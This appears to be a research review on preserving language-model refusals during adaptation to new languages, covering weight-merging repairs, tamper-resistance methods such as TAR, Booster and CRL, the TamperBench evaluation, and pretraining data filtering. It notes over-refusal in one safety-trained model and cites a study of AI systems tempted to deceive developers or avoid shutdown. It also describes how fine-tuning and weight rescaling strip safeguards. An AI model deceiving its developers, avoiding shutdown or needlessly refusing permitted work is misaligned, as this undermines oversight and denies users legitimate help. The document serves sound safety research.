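Computing a chat vector requires the base model. Yamaguchi and colleagues designed ElChat for developers who can't get the base model. The developer starts from the chat model, expands its vocabulary and continues pretraining it on raw text, which is likely to damage its chat behaviour. To limit the damage, the developer trains only the vocabulary tables and the network's first two and last two layers.

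The developer next averages each layer of the adapted model with the same layer of the original, which affects only the four layers that adaptation changed. The developer then copies back the original weights for the chat template's special tokens. Without this last step, Llama 3.1's average score on English school mathematics after adaptation fell from 58% to 37%.

The researchers adapted Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to Amharic, Bengali, Burmese, Gujarati, Sinhala, Tamil and Telugu. In these languages, ElChat scored about the same overall as the chat vector and better than the original chat models. For example, it raised Llama's accuracy on Telugu mathematics problems from 12% to 41%, while the chat vector raised it to 24%. ElChat generally kept more of the models' ability to follow English instructions than the chat vector did, although this still fell by up to 16 points.

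The safety results are much harder to use. Yamaguchi and colleagues translated three English tests into the seven languages. TruthfulQA measures whether a model picks true answers over common misconceptions. ToxiGen and ImplicitHate measure whether it assigns higher probability to harmless sentences than to hateful ones. ElChat scored higher than the original chat model on all three, by 1.4 to 20 points. The chat vector often scored higher than ElChat on the two hate tests, by up to 6 points, but with Llama it scored 11 points below the original model on TruthfulQA.

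None of these tests includes a harmful request, so a model that no longer refused anything could still score well. The scores may mostly reflect how well a model understands the language. Chat models that had only been trained on more raw text, with no attempt to restore their chat behaviour, also beat the originals on both hate tests, and raw web text teaches a model Tamil without teaching it to refuse. Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute ElChat's weaker scores on the hate tests to averaging with the original chat model, which had the lowest scores. On a test of refusals, however, any safety would have come from that original model. Their results therefore don't show whether an ElChat model would refuse to help with fraud in Tamil.

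### Averaging in the Chichewa and Māori models

BYOL, the method that Zamir and colleagues used for Chichewa and Māori, combines a chat vector with averaging. They first train a "language expert" from the Gemma 3 base model, using raw text and then instructions. The final model is

base + α × (chat − base) + β × (expert − base)

where α sets how much of the upstream chat training to add and β how much of the new language. They tried values that add up to 1, in which case the base weights cancel out and the result is a weighted average of the chat model and the expert. For Chichewa, they settled on 40% chat model and 60% expert, because that gave the best average score on Chichewa and English benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure refusals.

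Averaging the weights restored some safe behaviour in English. On a test of toxic continuations, where lower is better, the original 4B chat model scored 0.35, the Chichewa expert 4.79 and the averaged model 1.44. At 12B, averaging lowered the score from 4.26 to 0.85, still about four times the original model's 0.21. On a test of social bias, the averaged 12B model scored slightly better than the original.

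Zamir and colleagues ran these tests only in English, and none of the tests measures refusals, so there is no evidence that the model will refuse anything in Chichewa. The researchers acknowledge that merging is "unlikely to guarantee robust multilingual safety on its own". They recommend safety data built with the communities that speak each language, and guard models for single languages or small groups of related ones.

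Using only 40% of the chat training could also be a problem. When Huang and colleagues halved the chat vector for an adapted Chinese model that had no other instruction tuning, its score for answer quality fell from 7.07 to 4.61 out of 10. BYOL's expert has had instruction tuning, so it should still be able to hold a conversation, but its instruction data may contain few refusals to make up for the missing 60%.

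### Freezing the weights that matter most

Averaging is meant to undo damage that adaptation has already done. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates* (2025), a later paper by the ElChat researchers, describes a method meant to prevent that damage. The method starts from the chat model and freezes the half of its weights that seem most important to what it already does.

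To find those weights, they run 500 examples of the model's original instruction data through it. They score each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the signals that pass through it. They then add up the scores for each column of a weight table, freeze the highest-scoring half of the columns, and train the rest on raw text in the new language. Freezing whole columns worked better than freezing scattered weights, probably because it keeps pathways through the network intact.

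The researchers adapted OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public, to Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo, using 200 million tokens for each language. The table gives the average score out of 100 on a suite of English safety tests.

| Model | Original | All weights trained | Random half of columns frozen | Most important half frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 85.1 | 79.7 | 83.5 | 85.0 |
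| OLMo 2 13B | 82.1 | 73.7 | 78.3 | 80.5 |

The second column of scores shows how continued pretraining on a new language affects a chat model's safety in English. Scores fell by 5 to 8 points, a real but limited loss. Freezing even randomly chosen columns of weights prevented much of this loss, and choosing the columns carefully prevented most of the rest. The models with frozen columns still learned the new languages about as well as models with all their weights trained.

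The examples used to choose the columns don't need to be about safety. When Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted the 7B model to Igbo, the safety score was 84.9 using Alpaca and 85.1 using the original data. This helps developers working on models whose instruction data is secret.

However, they did not test safety in any of the five new languages. Like replay, the method can only protect refusals the model already had.

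### Adding safety back after fine-tuning

A developer may discover only after training that a model has lost its refusals. An early method for restoring them was RESTA, introduced by Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) in *LANGUAGE MODELS ARE HOMER SIMPSON!*. They wanted a vector containing only safety, but the chat vector also contains everything the model learned about being helpful. So they trained a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with helpful answers to make it unsafe, then subtracted the copy's weights from the original's. They added the resulting safety vector, scaled by one half, to each fine-tuned model.

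Researchers fine-tuned Llama on Alpaca in Chinese, Hindi and English, mixing English examples into the Chinese and Hindi data. They asked each model 550 harmful questions in English. The original Llama gave unsafe answers to 2.2% of them. The task scores come from a reasoning test in the language of the training data.

| Training | Unsafe before → after | Task score before → after |
|---|---|---|
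| Chinese, LoRA | 36.0% → 15.0% | 65.0 → 64.2 |
| Chinese, all weights | 28.9% → 7.1% | 65.8 → 65.8 |
| Hindi, LoRA | 21.2% → 6.2% | 41.5 → 40.6 |
| Hindi, all weights | 8.0% → 1.3% | 43.2 → 43.0 |
| English, LoRA | 33.2% → 13.5% | 90 → 89 |
| English, all weights | 34.0% → 9.4% | 90 → 90 |

The repair removed more than half of the unsafe answers in every case and lowered task performance by less than a point in all but one. Some of the 550 questions were also used to make the vector, which may have inflated the results, but unsafe answers fell by similar proportions on three other sets of questions.

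Bhardwaj and colleagues asked harmful questions in Chinese and Vietnamese but not in Hindi, so the Hindi rows show only how well a model trained in Hindi refuses in English. The repair was less complete in Chinese and Vietnamese. After LoRA training on Chinese, the model gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of the Chinese questions, and the vector reduced this to 38.9%. The original Llama's rate was 15.3%, so the vector reversed about 42% of the damage in Chinese, compared with 62% for the same model in English. When all weights were trained on Chinese, the vector reduced unsafe answers to the Vietnamese questions from 39.8% to 21.8%. Some of the other results for these two languages are unreliable, because the same three figures appear under both.

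*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) changes only some layers, to try to keep more of what the model learned in fine-tuning. For each layer, it treats the difference between the chat and base weights as the safe direction and checks how far fine-tuning has departed from it. If a layer has departed too far, SafeMERGE averages that layer's LoRA weights with those of a second copy of the model, which the researchers trained on up to 2,500 examples of safe answers.

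They compared it with RESTA on four models, each fine-tuned separately for mathematics and for medical questions. The table shows two of the eight cases. The unsafe rates come from one of their two sets of harmful requests.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics: unsafe | Accuracy | Llama 2 7B, medicine: unsafe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 11.3% | 73.8% | 5.0% | 55.2% |
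| Fine-tuned | 28.3% | 78.2% | 12.5% | 72.6% |
| Fine-tuned, with RESTA | 11.9% | 74.2% | 5.8% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuned, with SafeMERGE | 8.8% | 78.5% | 8.1% | 72.2% |

RESTA reduced task performance far more here than in the paper that introduced it. In the medical case, it made the model safer than SafeMERGE did but erased nearly everything the model had learned. The settings may explain the difference, since researchers seldom tune a rival method as carefully as their own. Developers who use RESTA should still measure task performance afterwards.

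Djuhera and colleagues tested SafeMERGE only in English, but one of their side experiments suggests how it might behave with a new language. When they chose layers by how far the weights had moved instead of by direction, Llama's mathematics accuracy fell to 42.1% because the method overwrote useful learning. Learning a language probably moves many weights a long way, so the choice of measure would matter even more. Learning Hausa might also push layers away from the safe direction for reasons unrelated to safety, in which case SafeMERGE would erase some of the Hausa.

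### What these methods need from the upstream developer

All of these methods need the weights of an upstream chat model that already refuses harmful requests well, and some also need the weights of its base model.

| Method | Needs the base model? | Needs besides raw text or the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat vector | Yes | Nothing |
| ElChat | No | Nothing |
| BYOL | Yes | Instructions in the new language and English |
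| Source-shielded updates | No | A few hundred ordinary instructions |
| RESTA | No | About 100 harmful questions with harmful answers |
| SafeMERGE | Yes, as tested | Up to 2,500 safety examples |

The models must also have the same structure, because the arithmetic pairs each weight with its counterpart. Sailor2's structure differs from Qwen2.5's, for example, so Qwen's chat vector can't simply be added to it. Vocabulary expansion causes a smaller mismatch because the new tokens have no counterparts in the original model, so ElChat leaves the vocabulary tables out of its averaging. AfriqueQwen would be a natural candidate for a chat vector if it began as a Qwen base model and kept its structure, as seems likely.

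The chat vector can be used only if the upstream developer releases the base model. Microsoft withheld Phi-4's base model for safety reasons, and Yamaguchi and colleagues list Velvet, EXAONE-3.5 and Trillion as also available only as chat models. Anyone adapting these models to a new language therefore cannot use the method with the best evidence of carrying refusals over. Microsoft could not solve this by publishing only the vector, because anyone could subtract it from the chat model to recover the base model.

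Withholding the base model makes a version without refusals only a little harder to get. Bhardwaj and colleagues needed just 100 examples to make an unsafe copy of a chat model. Much of the inconvenience of withholding the base model falls on developers who want to keep the refusals.

These developers can still use ElChat, source-shielded updates or RESTA. They could also try the method in *InstructionCP* (Chen, Hwang and Lee), which adds the chat template's markers to the raw text during continued pretraining so that the model doesn't forget how to hold a conversation. Of the methods that work without a base model, RESTA has the most direct evidence of restoring refusals outside English, though only in Chinese and Vietnamese.

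## Training a model to resist the removal of its safeguards

The methods described so far all require extra work from the adapting developer, such as mixing in refusals, freezing weights or merging models. An upstream developer could instead try to release a chat model that keeps its refusals through any later training. Researchers call this property tamper resistance, even when the changes to the weights are accidental. A hardened model is one trained to have this property.

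A hardened model would suit a team teaching it Hausa, because it would still refuse harmful requests in English afterward without any extra work. But researchers designed and tested these methods mostly to stop people from removing safeguards on purpose.

### How TAR works

The leading example is TAR (tampering attack resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It borrows from meta-learning, which prepares a model for later training, usually so that it will learn new tasks quickly. TAR instead aims to make the model very bad at learning a particular kind of task.

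The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, and then runs two nested loops. The inner loop simulates an attempt to remove the safeguard by fine-tuning a copy of the current weights for 64 steps. The outer loop measures how much of the safeguard is left at several points during the fine-tuning, calculates what change to the weights would have left more of it, and makes that change to the original model. The copy is then discarded, and the next round starts with a new one.

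Written as a formula, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model's weights after the simulated fine-tuning, and the average is over simulations with different data. L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is high when little of the safeguard remains. L_retain helps preserve the model's ordinary abilities. It adds the model's usual prediction error on harmless text to the squared distance between its hidden states on that text and those it had before TAR began. The two λ values set how much each loss counts.

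An exact solution would have to trace how each original weight influenced all 64 steps, which takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights. TAR instead treats the simulated fine-tuning as a fixed amount added to θ, so it can apply any improvement calculated for the copy directly to the original.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues wanted one set of models to withhold dangerous knowledge. When they rewarded a model for predicting dangerous text badly after the simulated fine-tuning, it did so for only the first few steps and then recovered. Rewarding uncertainty worked better. The model learned to spread its probability over all possible next tokens when the text concerned the restricted subject, and eventually did so throughout the 64 steps. For refusals, they used the loss from direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer a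 refusal to a harmful answer even after the simulated fine-tuning.

### What TAR achieved in 2024

Tamirisa and colleagues hardened three versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each meant to withhold expert knowledge of one subject. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning each version in 24 to 26 ways, usually for 500 steps. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%.

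| Restricted subject | Original model | TAR, before tampering | TAR, after tampering | Other subjects, original → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

The method was a large advance, since the best of four other methods left the model at 61.3% accuracy on biosecurity after the same treatment. Many researchers had doubted that such resistance was possible. The method also lowered accuracy on other subjects by about 10.6 points. A lower λ_TR reduced this loss but weakened the protection. With λ_TR at 1 instead of 4, the biosecurity model kept 62.5% accuracy on other subjects and recovered to 39.9% on biosecurity.

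Developers who adapt a model to a new language mostly need it to keep refusing harmful requests, and TAR's results on refusals were much weaker. After tampering, prompts designed to get around refusals succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% with the ordinary chat model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and others re-evaluated TAR later in 2024 and found that its reported resistance to 1,000 steps of fine-tuning depended on the order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to a bug that had made their tests reuse orderings from the hardening stage. They also found that their supposedly harmless training data contained a good deal of the restricted material. After they fixed both problems, the protection held consistently for 500 steps and varied beyond that.

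### Booster and CRL

Booster, from Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning where TAR simulates 64. It minimises

f(w) + λ × (h(w) − h(w′))

where w is the model's weights, f is the error on harmful requests paired with safe answers, h is the error on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and w′ is the weights after the simulated step. Suppose h is 2.0 before the step and 1.2 after it. Booster penalises the drop of 0.8, so the model learns to make little progress when somebody trains it on harmful answers. TAR would look only at its chosen measure after the simulated training, whatever the starting point. When Huang and colleagues tried simply keeping h high after the step, which is closer to TAR, the model often collapsed into repeating one word.

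*Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) uses contrastive representation learning (CRL) to move a model's hidden states for harmful and harmless conversations far apart. Training pulls the states for harmful conversations towards their shared average and away from their original positions. It keeps the states for harmless conversations near their original positions and pushes them away from the harmful average. CRL doesn't simulate fine-tuning. The researchers designed it to withstand adversarial prompts and direct interference with the model's inputs, so any resistance to later training is a side effect.

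### TamperBench

Each of these teams chose its own tests, so their claims are hard to compare. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TAMPERBENCH* to test models under the same conditions. They took 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and modified each in nine ways. Two of these modifications used harmless data, and the other seven were deliberately harmful.

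The researchers scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that comply, give specific details and sound convincing. For nearly every pairing of model and method, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result. They excluded any setting that lowered the model's score by more than a tenth on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with ten options per question. Without this limit, some modified models scored as extremely harmful but had lost so much ability that they could hardly have helped anyone.

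All 21 models could be made to score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90 in the worst case. Models with 32 and 70 billion parameters had similar or higher scores in preliminary runs, so larger models were no better protected.

TAR lowered the worst case from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any modification, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model and 0.10 for guessing. Part of the loss came from formatting, because the TAR model often wrote out an answer without giving its letter, but a more lenient grader raised the score only to 0.24. CRL kept its general ability but reached 0.87 in the worst case, almost the same as the undefended model.

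Estimates of how much TAR helps differ. With a second automatic scorer, its average harmfulness score after malicious modification was 0.41, against 0.76 for the undefended model. TAR also refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. The hardening therefore preserved some refusals, but a weaker model also tends to give vaguer harmful answers, which lowers the score even when it doesn't refuse.

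Hossain and colleagues say TAR's loss of ability is similar to the loss in the 2024 paper's biosecurity results. If they tested the biosecurity version, they measured refusals in a model hardened mainly to withhold biological knowledge, which would be a slightly unfair test of TAR. However, they also applied TAR to three models themselves. It reduced the average score under malicious modification from 0.85 to 0.79 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect in the other two.

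Six other methods did no better. Booster, CRL and two others stayed within 0.04 of the undefended average on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The remaining two failed to stop most of the harm and left the Llama models with MMLU-Pro scores of 0.07 to 0.09, no better than guessing. Two of the benchmark's authors had helped develop CRL, so they had no obvious reason to be biased against it.

These results fit a wider pattern described in a 2025 review by Stephen Casper and others, which Hossain and colleagues cite. The review found that papers proposing such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. In tests by outside teams, the best defences lasted several hundred steps.

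### Accidental and malicious modification

Hossain and colleagues distinguish malicious tampering, in which someone modifies a model so that it will help with harmful requests, from accidental tampering, in which benign fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals. Nearly all the developers adapting models in the earlier sections belong in the second group.

The two groups differ in ways that matter for designing safeguards. A malicious modifier can try dozens of settings and needs only one success, which anyone can then copy. A well-meaning developer would be glad to avoid weaknesses, and will probably use a learning rate that the upstream developer recommends or a set of refusals it supplies to mix into the training data.

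The harmless half of TamperBench is therefore more relevant to language adaptation. The researchers trained models on 1,350 book excerpts, either updating all the weights or using LoRA. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 afterwards, far below its 0.85 average after malicious modification. The model defended with CRL averaged 0.26.

That is a modest improvement, and it is uncertain how much of it comes from resistance to training. CRL makes a model more cautious from the start, so part of the gap may have existed before that training. But the researchers chose the settings that did the most damage, as they did for the malicious tests, so a developer using ordinary settings would probably do less harm to either model.

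They also ran a weaker version of the malicious test, because several of the methods were designed to resist weaker attacks. This version was a short training run on data that was 98% harmless, and they tuned the settings of two methods to resist it. Tuned Booster cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama 3 8B base model. A simplified form of TAR cut the score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Against a full-strength attack, the same tuned models all scored 0.82 or higher.

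Hossain and colleagues count this as malicious, but an adapting developer could easily do something similar by mistake. Web text in any language includes some harmful material, and a large machine-translated instruction set may contain a few harmful answers that nobody noticed. A model that stays safe when 2% of its training data is harmful would be useful to a developer who can't check every example. The result for Qwen3-8B is the most encouraging in the benchmark, but it may not carry over to other models.

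### Is ordinary adaptation easier to survive?

These results suggest that if no method can stop a determined attacker, upstream developers could aim for the more modest goal of refusals that survive ordinary adaptation. This ought to be easier and would help more people.

The scores partly support this argument. Harmless training did much less damage than malicious training, so hardening has less damage to prevent. Hardening that failed completely against strong attacks also helped against weak ones. Because the goal allows for cooperation, a hardened model could come with instructions, and the safeguard would only have to hold for developers who follow them.

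But even training with a harmless purpose can change a model a lot. Teaching it a new language requires large changes, whereas someone removing refusals has every reason to change little else, because the model's abilities are what make it useful. The book excerpts in TamperBench amounted to at most 2.8 million tokens of distinct text. Yamaguchi and colleagues used 200 million tokens for each language when they adapted OLMo 2, and AfriqueLLM used about 26 billion in total. A well-meaning developer may therefore put a model through thousands of times more training than any attacker in these tests.

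Some direct evidence also suggests that the easier goal, protecting refusals from harmless fine-tuning, is difficult. Hossain and colleagues implemented seven methods, including RSN-Tune, which was made specifically for this purpose. RSN-Tune looks for the neurons that respond consistently to harmful requests, excludes those that general tasks also need, and trains only the rest on refusals. Hossain and colleagues found no evidence that it helped, even when they ran the original developers' code.

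Safeguards that hide knowledge can be just as fragile. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that researchers have undone the leading methods for making a model forget hazardous material by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Someone fine-tuning a model for another purpose could therefore undo these safeguards by accident.

The argument seems right for light instruction tuning, where a few thousand examples change the model a little and Booster or CRL might make a real difference. It is still a guess for continued pretraining. The modest goal of preventing accidental loss of refusals doesn't help an upstream developer whose main fear is deliberate misuse. But it is much closer to what users of a Hausa or Quechua model need, because they are far more likely to encounter a model that lost its refusals by accident than one that somebody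 sabotaged.

### Resisting change while learning a language

A hardened model should resist losing its safeguards but still be able to learn a new language, which is a very large change. *Enemray* (2026), which adapts Google's Gemma 4 to Hassaniya, the Arabic spoken in Mauritania, describes the same tension in models that haven't been hardened. Hardening might ease the tension by protecting the model's refusals, or worsen it by making useful changes to the weights more difficult.

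The few measurements of how TAR models respond to later harmless training are fairly reassuring. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned two of their TAR models on economics texts. Accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7% in the biosecurity model and from 58.6% to 62.8% in the chemical one, while accuracy on the restricted subjects stayed within 2 points of its earlier level. TAR models can therefore still learn, but TAR had already lowered these models' general knowledge scores by about 12 points, and there is no comparison figure for an ordinary Llama trained on the same texts. Some of the gain may have been recovery of economics knowledge lost during TAR.

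Huang and colleagues found that hardening can even help a model learn a new task. After training on 1,000 harmless film reviews, the Booster model classified 92.9% of new reviews correctly, compared with 81.5% for a model with ordinary safety training. They suspect the ordinary model did worse because it had become too inclined to refuse. The experiment provides little evidence on whether Booster protects refusals from harmless data, because the reviews barely weakened refusals even in the ordinary model. It gave harmful answers 1.3% of the time, compared with 1.9% for the Booster model.

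When a tenth of the reviews were replaced with harmful examples, Booster cut the rate of harmful answers from 33.7% to 8.3% with 1,000 training examples, but only from 75.3% to 50.9% with 2,500. It may therefore help less in continued pretraining, which goes on for much longer.

Training a model to judge film reviews or answer economics questions in English also changes it very little compared with teaching it a language. Two features of hardening could cause particular trouble for developers adapting a model to a new language.

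Some methods are designed to make the model worse if somebody trains it on restricted or harmful material. When TAR successfully blocks an attempt to restore hazardous knowledge, the model's general ability also falls. Tamirisa and colleagues accept this when the user is malicious, but they warn that benign users would have to keep restricted material out of their data. This would be hard for someone gathering every available page in Hausa, because those pages will include health advice, biology lessons and news of epidemics. Tamirisa and colleagues missed such material in their own English data until they checked again. SDD (self-degraded defence), another method in TamperBench, is also designed so that malicious fine-tuning damages the model's general abilities. Nobody knows how much harmful text in a web collection would trigger this damage.

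Hardening a chat model's refusals against malicious users makes little sense if they can download the base model, which has no refusals, from the same page. An upstream developer who took that threat seriously would withhold the base model, but adapting developers need it to compute the chat vector. A developer who hardens the chat model only against accidental loss of its refusals can release both models.

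A developer who has both the base model and the chat model may be able to avoid this conflict. *Enemray* trains selected layers of the base model on Hassaniya, adds the resulting change in weights to the chat model, and then fine-tunes the result on conversations. In principle, a developer could add a language to a hardened chat model the same way, without putting the hardened weights through the long stage of training on raw text. However, TAR and Booster only simulate fine-tuning, so their results don't show what happens when someone adds a large change to the weights all at once.

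No published study seems to have continued pretraining a hardened model in a new language. TamperBench's only training in another language used French, which the models already knew, and the data was deliberately harmful. Testing this would take fairly little compute, since CRL's developers have already released a hardened Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Someone could train it and the ordinary version on the same 200 million tokens of Hausa, then compare how well each writes Hausa and how often each refuses harmful requests in Hausa and in English. It would also be useful to train the ordinary version with source-shielded updates. These need no help from the upstream developer, so hardening would be worth the effort only if it worked better.

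As with replay and frozen columns, even a perfect result in English would leave the Hausa refusals to be taught.

### Refusals that last longer

Some newer work tries to make refusals more durable by changing how the model learns them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filters dangerous material out of the pretraining data, and *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) tests whether one model can pass the safety it acquired in pretraining on to another. Writing better refusals takes fewer resources, and a developer adapting a model could do it too.

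*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) argues that refusals are easy to lose because they are so repetitive. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to a set of harmful requests began with the same four words. A stock apology has little to do with the particular request and sounds unlike the model's other writing. Training a model to produce one is much like training it to produce any fixed sentence, which it learns and forgets quickly.

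The NEST method replaces the stock apology with a reply that explains why the particular request is harmful and suggests a better alternative. Such replies are closer to what the model would write on its own. In one comparison, the gradient for a fixed refusal was about eight times as large as the gradient for a natural reply, so the natural reply required a much smaller adjustment.

The researchers taught base models to answer harmful requests with either fixed refusals or NEST replies, then trained them further on harmless data. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully.

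| Model | Fixed refusals, before → after harmless training | NEST replies, before → after harmless training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |

Both NEST models ended up safer than those trained with fixed refusals, but more than half of their answers were still harmful. Much of their advantage was there from the start. Harmful answers rose by 30 percentage points in the Qwen model with NEST replies and by 26 in the one with fixed refusals, so on this measure the NEST replies were no more durable. In Mistral the rises were nearly equal, at 60 and 63 points. Zhang and colleagues describe the benefit as better retention, but for these two models it looks more like better safety training to begin with.

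That is still useful to a developer who must write safety examples in the new language anyway. An explanation takes longer to write than an apology, which matters when the language has few annotators, but it may also be more useful to the reader. GPT-4o's replies for the Indonesian repair also gave reasons, and that repair worked well.

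## Filtering and safety data in pretraining

The methods covered so far protect refusals in a model that has already learned dangerous information. An upstream developer can also remove text on a dangerous subject before pretraining. If a model never learns how to make a virus more infectious, losing its refusals matters much less, because its answers on the subject will be useless.

In principle, filtering pretraining data suits language adaptation well. The protection doesn't depend on the model recognising a harmful request in a particular language, such as Hausa, so it should hold even in languages that nobody tested. But adaptation adds a great deal of new text, and some of it may teach the model what the filter kept out.

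### How *Deep Ignorance* chose what to remove

For *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered out biology that might help someone develop a biological weapon. They started from 24,453 scientific papers that biosecurity researchers use as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. A language model extracted technical terms from most of these papers, and the team kept 6,178 that weren't too common in general biology.

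The filter flags any document containing at least two of the terms. The strong version discards everything it flags, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The weak version does the same for most of the training, but in the final stage it sends flagged documents to a small classifier, which keeps the harmless ones. Each version used less than 1% of the total computation.

In tests, the term list caught 98% of the relevant papers, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. The terms include "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and *Aedes albopictus*, a mosquito that spreads dengue. So the strong filter probably removes a fair amount of ordinary public-health writing, which a developer building a health assistant would want to keep.

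The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of English text. The first biology test includes four possible answers in the prompt. The second leaves them out and checks which one the model assigns the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on both.

| Training data | Restricted biology, options shown | Restricted biology, options hidden | General knowledge and reasoning |
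|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They lost little or no general ability. But the unfiltered model didn't know much of this biology either, so filtering had little to remove.

### What later training could restore

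The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by training them on the removed papers. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, or 305 million tokens, compared with several hundred steps for TAR and similar methods.

In a test more relevant to developers who adapt models, the researchers repeated the training with Wikipedia text instead of the papers, and the filtered models' scores on the restricted biology did not change. The same harmless training quickly wore away the protection from circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal state when a prompt concerns the restricted subject.

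Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the information that had been removed. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using the passages this way, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage containing the answer. An adapted model that searches the web would have the same weakness.

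The computation needed to undo the filter is also cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that it would cost less than $100 for the *Deep Ignorance* models. They also trained protein models on data with no viral proteins, then restored the lost performance for about $80 or less by training on the missing proteins. Getting the right data may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues note that the papers and test questions they relied on cost over $200,000 to produce.

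Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the resistance is an artefact of how the weights are scaled. Part of a language model works by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Multiplying the query weights by 8 and dividing the key weights by 8 leaves the products and the model's answers unchanged, but later training then changes the weights at different speeds.

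After 293 steps of training on biology questions, the rescaled filtered *Deep Ignorance* model caught up with the unfiltered one on those questions, at about 69%. On new questions, the unfiltered model scored 60.0%, while the filtered model scored 45.3% without rescaling and 54.0% with it. Rescaling closed more than half of that gap but not all of it, so "artefact" seems too strong for such a short experiment. The result is still a serious objection to relying on filtering against a determined attacker. It matters less for someone teaching the model Hausa, who has no reason to rescale it.

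### Adding examples of good conduct

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) wanted the model to see harmful subjects during pretraining in a form that teaches it how to handle them. They scored web pages from 0 to 5 for harm and had a language model rewrite the moderately harmful ones with context and warnings. For example, a postcard of a lynching became a parent's explanation of racism to a child. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and then into articles about why the request was wrong.

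They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures, gave each the same safety fine-tuning, and then trained it on school mathematics. Before the mathematics training, all the models refused nearly all harmful requests. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded afterwards.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
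| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

The full method also puts a warning marker in harmful passages during pretraining, so software can later steer the model away from text likely to contain the marker. This lowered the rate to about 8%.

The most surprising result is in the second row, where removing harmful text made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model has to see harmful material to learn how to respond to it. The timing of safety data may also matter. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that refusals often survived harmless fine-tuning best when the safety data began 20% to 60% of the way through pretraining.

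In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added generated stories, articles and papers about AI systems to the training text. In these, an AI faces a temptation, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding being shut down, and behaves well. They made up about 1% of the training text. The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios with a good and a bad option. The ordinary base model chose the bad option 45% of the time, while the model trained with the added text chose it 9% of the time. On subjects the added text did not cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

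The difference remained after instruction and safety training. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9%. The rates stayed about the same after the researchers trained the models on another 728 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and programming exercises.

That is one of the longest tests of harmless training in this field, and the result is encouraging. But the models without the added text also changed little, so the training did little to weaken safeguards in either group, and the test can't show that pretraining makes good behaviour more durable. The scenarios also measure what a model says an AI should do, which is quite different from whether it refuses to write a phishing email.

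### Passing safety on to other models

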